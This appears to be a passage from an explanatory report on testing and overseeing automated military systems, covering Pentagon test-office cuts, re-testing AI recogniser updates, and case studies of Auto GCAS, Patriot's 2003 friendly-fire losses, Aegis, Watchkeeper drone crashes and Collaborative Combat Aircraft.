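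The auditors found that the changes had streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity. Staff told GAO that they had taken on more programmes, or programmes in unfamiliar fields, and that this made weapons more likely to reach troops with undocumented shortfalls. They also lost access to test data for about two months when work on a support contract stopped. Their colleagues had just lost their jobs, which may have influenced their accounts, and the auditors did not identify a weapon that had reached troops with undocumented faults. Such a weapon would be hard to identify, though, because the office itself is responsible for documenting faults.

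Fast purchases get the least attention. *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (Scanlon, 2026) reports that in February 2026 the oversight list included 15 of roughly 110 programmes on the "middle tier" route, which skips some usual acquisition steps. Staff also worried that the services might choose that route to avoid certain tests. The office could easily leave an urgent counter-drone purchase unexamined.

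The public can also see less. In August, *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026) reported that the office had removed all its public reports from its website. Those reports helped other buyers as well as Congress. A team that wants to know how operators coped with an earlier counter-drone console now has to find someone who was at the trial.

Congress has objected, so far without much effect. In January 2026 lawmakers attached a non-binding statement of support for the office to a spending bill, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Lawmakers Boost Key Pentagon Test Office Slashed by Hegseth* (2026). The defence bill that the U.S. House of Representatives released in December has a section on the availability of the office's annual reports and on its deputy directors, whose senior posts the reorganisation had abolished.

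The test manual still applies to programmes that are off the oversight list, and the services have their own operational test agencies. The invented programme should book one of these agencies early and budget for it. It should also give the testers the right to send their report directly to whoever accepts the risk. If the report goes through the programme manager first, that official may read "generally satisfactory performance" instead of a 10 per cent failure rate for stops.

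### Re-testing after an update

An update can make a recogniser more accurate and still make the operator's job harder. In 2019 Gagan Bansal and colleagues proposed a compatibility score to measure this:

compatibility = cases that both versions get right / cases that the old version got right

Suppose the old recogniser in the invented system is right on 930 of 1,000 cases and the new one on 950, but the new one fails on 30 that the old one got right. Both versions are right on 900 cases, so compatibility is 900 / 930, or 96.8 per cent.

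The new version corrects 50 of the old version's 70 errors but still makes the other 20. It also makes 30 new ones, so three in five of its 50 errors occur where operators have learned to trust the system. Suppose operators catch 60 per cent of the errors they are familiar with and 20 per cent of the others.

| Recogniser | Familiar errors | Unfamiliar errors | Errors left after the operator's check |
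|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 70 | 0 | 28 |
| New, on the first day | 20 | 30 | 32 |
| New, once operators have relearned it | 50 | 0 | 20 |

The more accurate recogniser leaves more errors at first, and improves results only once operators have relearned where it fails. In experiments with people, Bansal and colleagues also found that a more accurate update could reduce the joint performance of the person and the AI if it conflicted with what the person had learned. They found that ordinary training methods do not produce compatible updates, and proposed a method that penalises new errors more heavily than old ones. This method may reduce accuracy somewhat, so a buyer could ask the supplier for two candidate updates and compare them.

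The score gives every case equal weight, even though three new errors on helicopters at dusk might be a reason to refuse the update, while thirty on kites would be a nuisance. The invented programme should check the list of new failures as well as the score, and set a separate limit for friendly aircraft. It should work out both the score and the failures on the cases it has withheld from the supplier. Retraining involves chance, so a supplier can produce a different recogniser from exactly the same data. Even an update described as "no change" therefore needs the comparison.

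Most of the re-testing can be quick. Software can run both versions on the reserved cases in about an hour, and any run-time monitor needs no new verification. The work with operators takes longer, because they need to see examples of the new failures and then repeat the planted-error test with those cases included. Before that, the base could expose the new version to real traffic at little risk by running it in the background for a week, recording its labels without showing them to anyone or letting them trigger a launch.

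Users at the front may object that testing takes too long when the enemy changes drones every few weeks. Refusing an update is also risky if the old recogniser cannot detect the new drones. Section 1513 of the House Armed Services Committee's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, a bill from May 2026, addressed this by requiring the Pentagon to set rules for "rapid revalidation" of autonomous systems. In an emergency, the hypothetical programme could install an update after the automated comparison alone, but suspend automatic launches until the operators have completed their test.

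A recogniser can also go out of date without any update, because the objects it has to identify change. The Department of Defense manual requires programmes to decide in advance what will trigger new tests after fielding, and testers to support monitoring of the fielded system and rollback to earlier versions. For the invented system, the triggers might be a new type of drone, a change in the base's air traffic, or a month in which operators overrule the recogniser twice as often as usual. The console already records every refusal, so tracking the last trigger would take almost no extra work.

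## How the choices turned out in four programmes

Trials only sample what a system will do in service. Service history adds to the evidence from trials, because crews have used these systems in bad weather, in a hurry and in situations the designers did not expect. Three of the four programmes have a long history of such use: a system that keeps fighters from flying into the ground, the Patriot air-defence missile and Britain's Watchkeeper drone. The fourth, the US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft, is much newer, but its buyers have purchased the autonomy software separately from the aircraft.

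### Automatic ground collision avoidance

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes over a fighter that is about to hit the ground, pulls it up and gives control back to the pilot. Pilots fly into the ground because they pass out in hard turns, lose their sense of which way is up, or concentrate on a target for too long. Earlier systems only warned them. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* (Whitcomb et al., 2011) argued that further large cuts in accidents would require a system that could also fly the aircraft, since a warning depends on the pilot to act.

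The US Air Force began fitting Auto GCAS to F-16s in autumn 2014. As Doby (2014) explains in *F-16 collision-avoidance system could save lives*, the software compares a digital map of the terrain with the aircraft's position and velocity. According to Air Combat Command, the system first prompts the pilot to act. If the pilot does nothing, it rolls the aircraft upright and puts it into a climb at 5 g, or five times the force of gravity.

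Airman Magazine's *Point Of Recovery* gives the system's three requirements in order of priority:

1. Do no harm. The system must not make the aircraft lose control, exceed its limits or put the pilot in danger.
2. Do not interfere. The pilot must still be able to fly low, attack ground targets and keep close formation.
3. Prevent collisions.

The collision avoidance system's requirements rank preventing collisions last. Engineers use this ranking to decide what to do when the requirements conflict. If pulling up earlier would save a few more aircraft but disrupt ordinary attack runs, the system has to wait.

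A simplified calculation shows how much waiting matters. A fighter that dives at 30 degrees and 250 metres a second loses 125 metres of height every second. Suppose it takes one second to roll upright and then pulls up at 5 g. Gravity cancels about one of the five, so the aircraft follows a curve with a radius of

r = v² / 4g = 250² / 39.2 ≈ 1,600 metres

and loses about r × (1 − cos 30°), or 210 metres, before it levels out. With the roll, the recovery takes about 340 metres. A system that also gave the pilot five seconds to respond to a warning would have to start at about 965 metres, and it would interrupt every attack in which the pilot meant to dive lower than that.

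Late activation also reduces the conflict over who is in charge, because a pilot who intended to pull up would normally have done so by then. Pilots can still override the system, as Defence Blog notes, so they keep the final say if the map is wrong. As early as 1998, a team made 29 test flights with more than 350 manoeuvres, partly to find out whether the system would interfere with normal tactics. When work on an operational version began in earnest, the team wanted it to be "nuisance free", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

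Auto GCAS gives the pilot almost no explanation, but it is predictable because it has one trigger and one manoeuvre. Hobbs and colleagues credit this predictability with helping pilots accept the system. Joseph Lyons, Nhut Ho and colleagues studied F-16 pilots' trust through interviews and surveys around the time the system entered service. Reports of pilots it had saved increased trust, but pilots worried about it taking over when they did not need it. These studies measured pilots' opinions of the system, so they do not show whether some pilots now fly closer to the ground because they expect it to rescue them.

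The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. The count is undated, so the total may now be higher. The manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, had earlier counted nine aircraft and ten pilots. Counting a save means judging what would otherwise have happened, but some saves are hard to dispute. Footage published in 2016 shows a student pilot losing consciousness in a hard turn over Arizona. The instructor, in another aircraft, calls on the student to recover, and the system pulls the jet out of its dive.

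Other figures are forecasts. The laboratory says Auto GCAS can prevent 98 per cent of the crashes in which a working F-16 flies into the ground. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* cites an official estimate that the system will prevent more than 26 collisions over the life of the F-35 fleet, which began to receive it in 2019. Air Education and Training Command's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026) reports that the Air Force was still expanding and upgrading the F-16 version in May 2026.

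Buyers of other systems can copy Auto GCAS's ranked priorities more easily than its results. Auto GCAS needs only a map and quantities that instruments measure well, such as height and speed, whereas the recogniser in the invented base-defence system has to identify objects.

### Patriot in 2003

Patriot is an American ground-based system that shoots down missiles and aircraft. Its computers classify each radar track and show the result as an icon on the operator's screen, according to MIT Technology Review. Its designers and the Army chose a high degree of automation because a heavy missile attack leaves little time for each decision. Operators could intervene, but their display showed the software's classification and little of the evidence behind it.

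Patriot did well against missiles in the Iraq war of 2003. The Defense Science Board (2005), an advisory panel to the Pentagon, reported that Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, with eight successes and one probable success.

Patriot also killed three allied aircrew. On the night of 22 March a battery shot down a British Tornado returning to Kuwait, killing both crew members. On 2 April Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. Between these two incidents, a Patriot radar targeted an American F-16, which fired on the radar, according to FlightGlobal (2004).

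The board found that the software had classified one of the two lost aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and the other as a ballistic missile. Several safeguards that might have corrected these labels were weak:

- The coded radio exchange by which friendly aircraft identify themselves "performed very poorly", as it had in many exercises.
- Patriot batteries, radar aircraft and ships did not share a reliable picture of the sky, so a battery could be "very much alone".
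- The operating procedure was "largely automatic", and the Army had trained operators to trust the software.

The procedure suited a war with many enemy missiles and few friendly aircraft, but the coalition flew 41,000 sorties in 30 days. In that time, by the board's count, Patriot engaged nine missiles and shot down two friendly aircraft. That is about one loss per 20,000 sorties, but two of Patriot's 11 targets were friendly. An operator who considered only the low error rate per flight would have been far too confident about any particular launch.

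The same arithmetic shows a weakness in the threshold that the invented base-defence programme chose. It allows three launches at friendly aircraft per 10,000 friendly flights, whereas Patriot's record in 2003 was about 0.5 losses per 10,000. Over 41,000 flights, the threshold would permit 12 such launches. A programme should therefore multiply any acceptable rate by the number of flights it expects in wartime and ask whether the commander would accept the result.

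#### How the errors combined

The British inquiry into the loss of the Tornado described how several faults combined in about a minute. The software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were broad enough to fit the descending aircraft. The battery's communications equipment had not arrived, so its crew could not easily check with others. The Tornado's identification signal had probably failed. The crew had trained to recognise general threats but not to spot false alarms. When they saw what looked like a missile coming straight at them, they fired in self-defence. The inquiry thought that if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

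People have disagreed about which fault mattered most. Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile* contrasts a British emphasis on the Tornado's faulty signal with an unofficial account that blames Patriot's classification. These explanations are compatible, because a working signal could have corrected the wrong classification, and a correct classification would have made the missing signal less dangerous.

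The F/A-18 was lost in a different way. In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who writes on autonomous weapons, says that crews were by then keeping their launchers on standby as a precaution. When a ballistic missile seemed to be approaching, the officer in charge ordered the launchers to "ready", intending to prepare for a decision. But the software was in automatic firing mode and only standby had prevented it from firing, so the missiles launched at once.

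SpaceNews summarised the board's findings as showing that Patriot had "too much autonomy". That description fits the F/A-18 shootdown better than the Tornado one, in which a Patriot crew decided to fire. The crew needed better evidence or more time, and an extra approval step would have done little to protect the Tornado because the approver would have seen the same missile icon.

The board asked for more operator control, for changes to software, displays and training to support it, and for safe corridors for returning aircraft. It also expected Patriot to merge gradually into a better-connected successor, the Medium Extended Air Defense System, but in 2011 the Pentagon decided not to buy that system. The Army has since developed a separate command system that links radars and launchers. Training proved harder to change. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who studied Patriot crews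 for the Army, wrote in 2017 that they still did not get enough of the deep practice needed to supervise such a complex system.

The board's full report is classified, and the board said it often had too little data to establish the exact causes. Riggs (2004) complained in *Blue On Blue*, a television investigation, that secrecy surrounded the Army's inquiry into White's death.

### Whether Aegis handled automation better

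Writers on autonomous weapons, including Scharre, often contrast Patriot with Aegis, the radar and missile system on US Navy cruisers and destroyers. Before a mission, an Aegis crew writes rules, called doctrine, that specify which kinds of track the system may engage and how much it may do without a person. The captain can switch these rules on and off. Most settings leave the decision to fire with a person, but there is an automatic setting for attacks too fast for the crew to handle. A physical switch can block all firing. In Scharre's account, Aegis crews treat the automation as a way to carry out the captain's intentions, whereas the Patriot crews of 2003 trusted the software's judgement.

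People did use the two systems differently, and that difference supports the Defense Science Board's recommendation of more operator control. It is much weaker evidence that Aegis crews make fewer mistakes.

In July 1988 the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. A person made the decision. Unlike the Patriot crews, who trusted a wrong label, the Vincennes crew had correct information. The ship's recorded data showed that the airliner was climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them. The large screens did not show altitude, so the crew could only tell whether the aircraft was climbing by comparing successive numbers on a small display. The Navy's investigators concluded that stress and the expectation of an attack had distorted the crew's reading of the data.

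A more recent case is closer to Patriot. In December 2024 the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea, and both crew members ejected. The ship had been defending against drones and missiles while friendly aircraft returned to their carrier. The Navy's investigation criticised the decision to fire and found problems with the ship's identification equipment and with training alongside the rest of the carrier group.

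The two systems also faced different conditions in 2003. Patriot batteries were on land near the routes of thousands of returning aircraft and had to deal with ballistic missiles that arrived with little warning. Aegis ships at sea did not face this combination, so the fact that no ship had a similar accident does not show how an Aegis crew would have done in a Patriot battery's position. The Defense Science Board named Aegis only once in its findings, as another part of the air defences that failed to share information properly.

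A fair comparison would need the number of friendly aircraft each system tracked under threat, as well as the number it shot down, and nobody has published those figures. Until someone does, a buyer can reasonably adopt Aegis's adjustable rules and thorough training, but should not expect them to prevent wrongful engagements without good identification and a display that people can read under stress.

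### Watchkeeper at Boscombe Down

Watchkeeper was a British Army surveillance drone built by Thales and based on an Israeli design, the Hermes 450. Its operators sent commands from a ground station, and an onboard computer flew the aircraft, including take-off and landing. The computer aborted a landing if it detected any of a long list of problems. Operators could switch off some of these protections one at a time, or all the automatic ones at once with a command called master override.

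On 2 November 2015 Watchkeeper WK006 crashed while landing in low cloud at Boscombe Down in southern England. Nobody was hurt, but the aircraft was beyond economical repair. The military panel investigating the crash traced it to the software's method of detecting a landing.

The Hermes 450 had a mechanical switch on its landing gear to detect touchdown, and the switch sometimes failed. The Army wanted Watchkeeper to land on rough strips, where such a switch was more likely to break, so Thales replaced it with a calculation. When the laser altimeters read less than a metre, the software checked briefly for the jolt and downward pitch of a touchdown. Watchkeeper still had a mechanical switch on its nosewheel, which kept the radar and a powerful laser from operating on the ground, but the flight computer did not use it.

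The altimeters could mistake cloud for the ground. On the first two approaches they did so more than 300 feet up, where the landing sequence began. The software started checking for a touchdown and aborted when it did not complete the landing sequence in the time allowed. These aborts kept the aircraft safe, but the messages on the crew's screens did not refer to the false height. On both approaches the crew saw "LAND STATUS TIMEOUT", which referred to an internal timer, and on the second they also briefly saw "Air Jump", the software's term for a bounce.

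After the first abort, the crew ordered the aircraft to land again, expecting it to rejoin the approach. It turned towards the start of the landing route instead, so they aborted manually. After the second abort, they discussed the problem with the officer who had authorised the flight and selected master override to make sure the aircraft would land. The table shows what happened on the third approach.

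| Seconds before impact | True height | What the software did |
|---|---|---|
| 62 | 362 feet | Took a reflection from cloud for the ground and began looking for a touchdown |
| 61 | About 350 feet | Treated a sharp downward pitch as a touchdown, then recorded a bounce |
| 59 | About 330 feet | Reached the time limit, but did not abort because of the override |
| 58 | 325 feet | Recorded that the aircraft was on the ground |
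| 22 | 136 feet | Found that the laser altimeters were unreliable and stopped using them |
| 1.5 | 23 feet | Pushed the nose down to press the nosewheel onto the runway |

The software rejected the altimeters at 136 feet but kept the conclusion it had drawn from them, that the aircraft had landed. The aircraft hit the runway at an angle of 35 degrees. According to The Register's *Poor software design led to second £1m Army spy drone crash* (2016), without master override the drone would have aborted the landing and tried again.

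The crew's official instructions included a procedure for landing in low cloud, which involved switching off one of the protections, and the panel found that this had led them to regard such a landing as safe and normal. The captain also reported feeling pressure to land within the crew's permitted duty period, despite knowing that plenty of it remained. The captain knew, too, that it would be dark within 90 minutes. The aircraft had taken off with fuel for about 14 hours and had flown for less than five. The crew knew that the airfield would most likely extend their half-hour runway slot if they reported a technical problem.

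The operators could also still have stopped the landing, because master override did not disable the manual abort button. An abort would have reset the false landing signal. Pressing the button at any time in the 57 seconds after the software recorded a landing and before it pushed the nose down would probably have saved the aircraft. But the only signs of trouble were the timeout message and a brief report of a bounce. The crew had the authority and time to abort, but not the information to see why they should. A message such as "computer reads height as 1 metre; satellite height 110 metres" would have been far more useful.

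The panel named three direct causes: the use of the laser altimeters at that point in the approach, the cloud, and flawed software logic. It called the decision to fly with low cloud forecast a contributory factor. It recommended changing the software so that it could not record a landing while the aircraft was airborne.

#### The other Watchkeeper crashes

In a similar crash in Wales in October 2014, another Watchkeeper's software had detected a false touchdown in turbulence. FlightGlobal reports that this crew, too, had selected master override, because they were concerned about how the altimeters would perform over a wet runway. According to IBTimes UK's *Oops! Multi-million pound UK Army surveillance drone crashed due to computer glitch*, the inquiry found that the software had worked "as designed but not as intended" and that the manufacturer had supplied too little information about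 the override.

The Army and Thales described Watchkeeper as an all-weather aircraft. Shephard Media's *Watchkeeper all-weather capability ‘not true’* reported that the head of the Defence Safety Authority, which oversees British military safety, rejected that description after the Boscombe Down crash. Two more aircraft crashed in early 2017. Janes quotes Lieutenant General Richard Felton, a former head of the authority, as criticising Thales and the ministry for "not fully understanding how the Watchkeeper works" and for giving crews a disproportionately complex system. The reports on those crashes recommended more than 50 modifications.

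In June 2018 a crew's intervention again caused a crash, this time by stopping a climb that the aircraft would have completed. The aircraft landed too far along a runway in Wales, and its computer did not register the touchdown. Near the end of the runway, it automatically began to climb so that it could try to land again. The pilot cut the engine at a height of 12 metres, and the aircraft glided into a tree near a school, according to Forces News' *Military Drone Crashed Into A Tree In Wales, MOD Report Reveals* (2019).

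By then the Army had lost five of its 54 Watchkeepers in crashes. Thales said it had already dealt with the "vast majority" of the recommendations, but this was the company's own assessment and did not cover how crews performed with the modified aircraft. In November 2024 the British government announced that it would retire Watchkeeper, citing the need for newer technology.

A buyer could have found much of this with a simple test. For the invented base-defence system, testers could turn on each override in a simulator, feed the system one false sensor reading at a time, and ask operators what they think is happening. If operators cannot tell a false alarm from a real one, the console should not let them switch off the protection with a single command.

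### Collaborative Combat Aircraft

The US Air Force wants uncrewed jets that carry extra missiles and sensors alongside its crewed fighters. In April 2024 it chose General Atomics and Anduril to build the first of these Collaborative Combat Aircraft. General Atomics' YFQ-42A first flew in August 2025, and Anduril's YFQ-44A first flew in October.

The Air Force bought the aircraft's "mission autonomy" from other companies. This software turns an instruction such as "search this area" into routes, formations and use of sensors. Collins Aerospace supplied it for the General Atomics aircraft and Shield AI for Anduril's. Each aircraft's maker remains responsible for the software that keeps it in the air. The two kinds of software exchange information through the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture, a set of interfaces that the government controls. If this works, the Air Force can replace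 one supplier's mission software without buying a new aircraft, and can run the same software on different aircraft.

This division also makes it easier to keep the aircraft's behaviour within limits, because the flight software can reject a command that would overstress the aircraft, much as a run-time monitor does. But it creates a new source of faults. If the mission software commands a sharp turn to avoid a missile and the flight software allows only a gentle one, the aircraft may seem to the pilot to be ignoring its task, and each supplier can blame the other. A buyer therefore has to test the two together and make one organisation responsible for explaining their combined behaviour.

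Fighter pilots will direct these aircraft by giving them tasks, since nobody can fly a second jet by hand while flying their own. Air Force officials have said that people will make the decisions to use lethal force. It is less certain how much a pilot can supervise during a fight. Using a screen to redirect an uncrewed aircraft takes a pilot's eyes off the sky, but a pilot who does not check the screen may miss a sign that the aircraft has interpreted an instruction wrongly.

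In 2025 the Air Force's research laboratory announced that the pilots of an F-16 and an F-15E had each controlled two XQ-58A drones in a training scenario over Florida. In February 2026 the Air Force announced that it had integrated both mission software products with the new aircraft through the government's architecture. An earlier research programme tested greater autonomy, but not on these aircraft. In 2023 machine-learning software flew the X-62A, the modified F-16 later used to test flight limits, in mock dogfights against a crewed F-16. DARPA said the safety pilots on board did not have to take over during the dogfights.

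The companies themselves have reported other results. General Atomics, Lockheed Martin and L3Harris announced that an F-22 pilot had used a tablet in October 2025 to command an MQ-20, an older General Atomics drone that stood in for the new aircraft. Anduril said that the YFQ-44A had flown semi-autonomously from its first flight, with nobody steering it by stick and throttle. Collins and General Atomics said that the YFQ-42A had carried out commands from a person on the ground for more than four hours.

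These results, up to February 2026, show that pilots can send tasks to uncrewed jets and that software from one company can fly another company's aircraft. They come from demonstrations, and the announcements gave no figures for how often pilots correctly predicted what their uncrewed aircraft would do, how quickly they noticed a mistake, or how well they flew their own aircraft in the meantime. The Air Force needs those figures before it can decide how many aircraft to put under one pilot.

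### What the cases have in common

In two of the accidents, a person gave a command that did more than they intended. The Patriot officer ordered the launchers to "ready", which removed the last barrier to automatic firing. The Watchkeeper crew selected master override because they wanted the aircraft to land, but this switched off the check that had twice kept it from crashing. By contrast, a pilot who overrides Auto GCAS cancels one manoeuvre whose purpose is obvious. Designers of Collaborative Combat Aircraft will face the same problem as in the two accidents whenever a short order from a busy pilot changes several things at once. On the console of the invented base-defence system, the control that authorises automatic launches should display its immediate effect, for example "two interceptors will launch now at tracks 12 and 14".

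The systems also did worst in conditions their designers had not planned for. The Army had prepared Patriot crews for heavy missile attacks, but many friendly aircraft were flying overhead. Watchkeeper's landing logic treated anything less than a metre below the aircraft as the ground. Auto GCAS has an easier task because mountains do not move and no enemy disguises them, though it too depends on an accurate map and position.

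None of this proves that a particular level of automation is right. People tend to study these programmes because something dramatic happened in them, and thousands of uneventful flights and watches produce no inquiry report. Auto GCAS's owners count its saves, but there is no count of the missions it disrupted. Patriot's automation contributed to three deaths and may also have helped to stop nine missiles, and nobody can know how many of those would have got through if launches had been slower. Investigators who know that an aircraft crashed also find warning signs easier to recognise than the crew did at the time.

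The older cases are also limited as a guide to new purchases because Auto GCAS, Patriot and Watchkeeper relied mainly on rules that engineers had written. Investigators could trace Watchkeeper's error through a short chain of conditions and recommend changing one of them. If a neural network had determined when the aircraft was on the ground, investigators could still have rerun it and varied its inputs, but they might not have found one faulty rule to correct.
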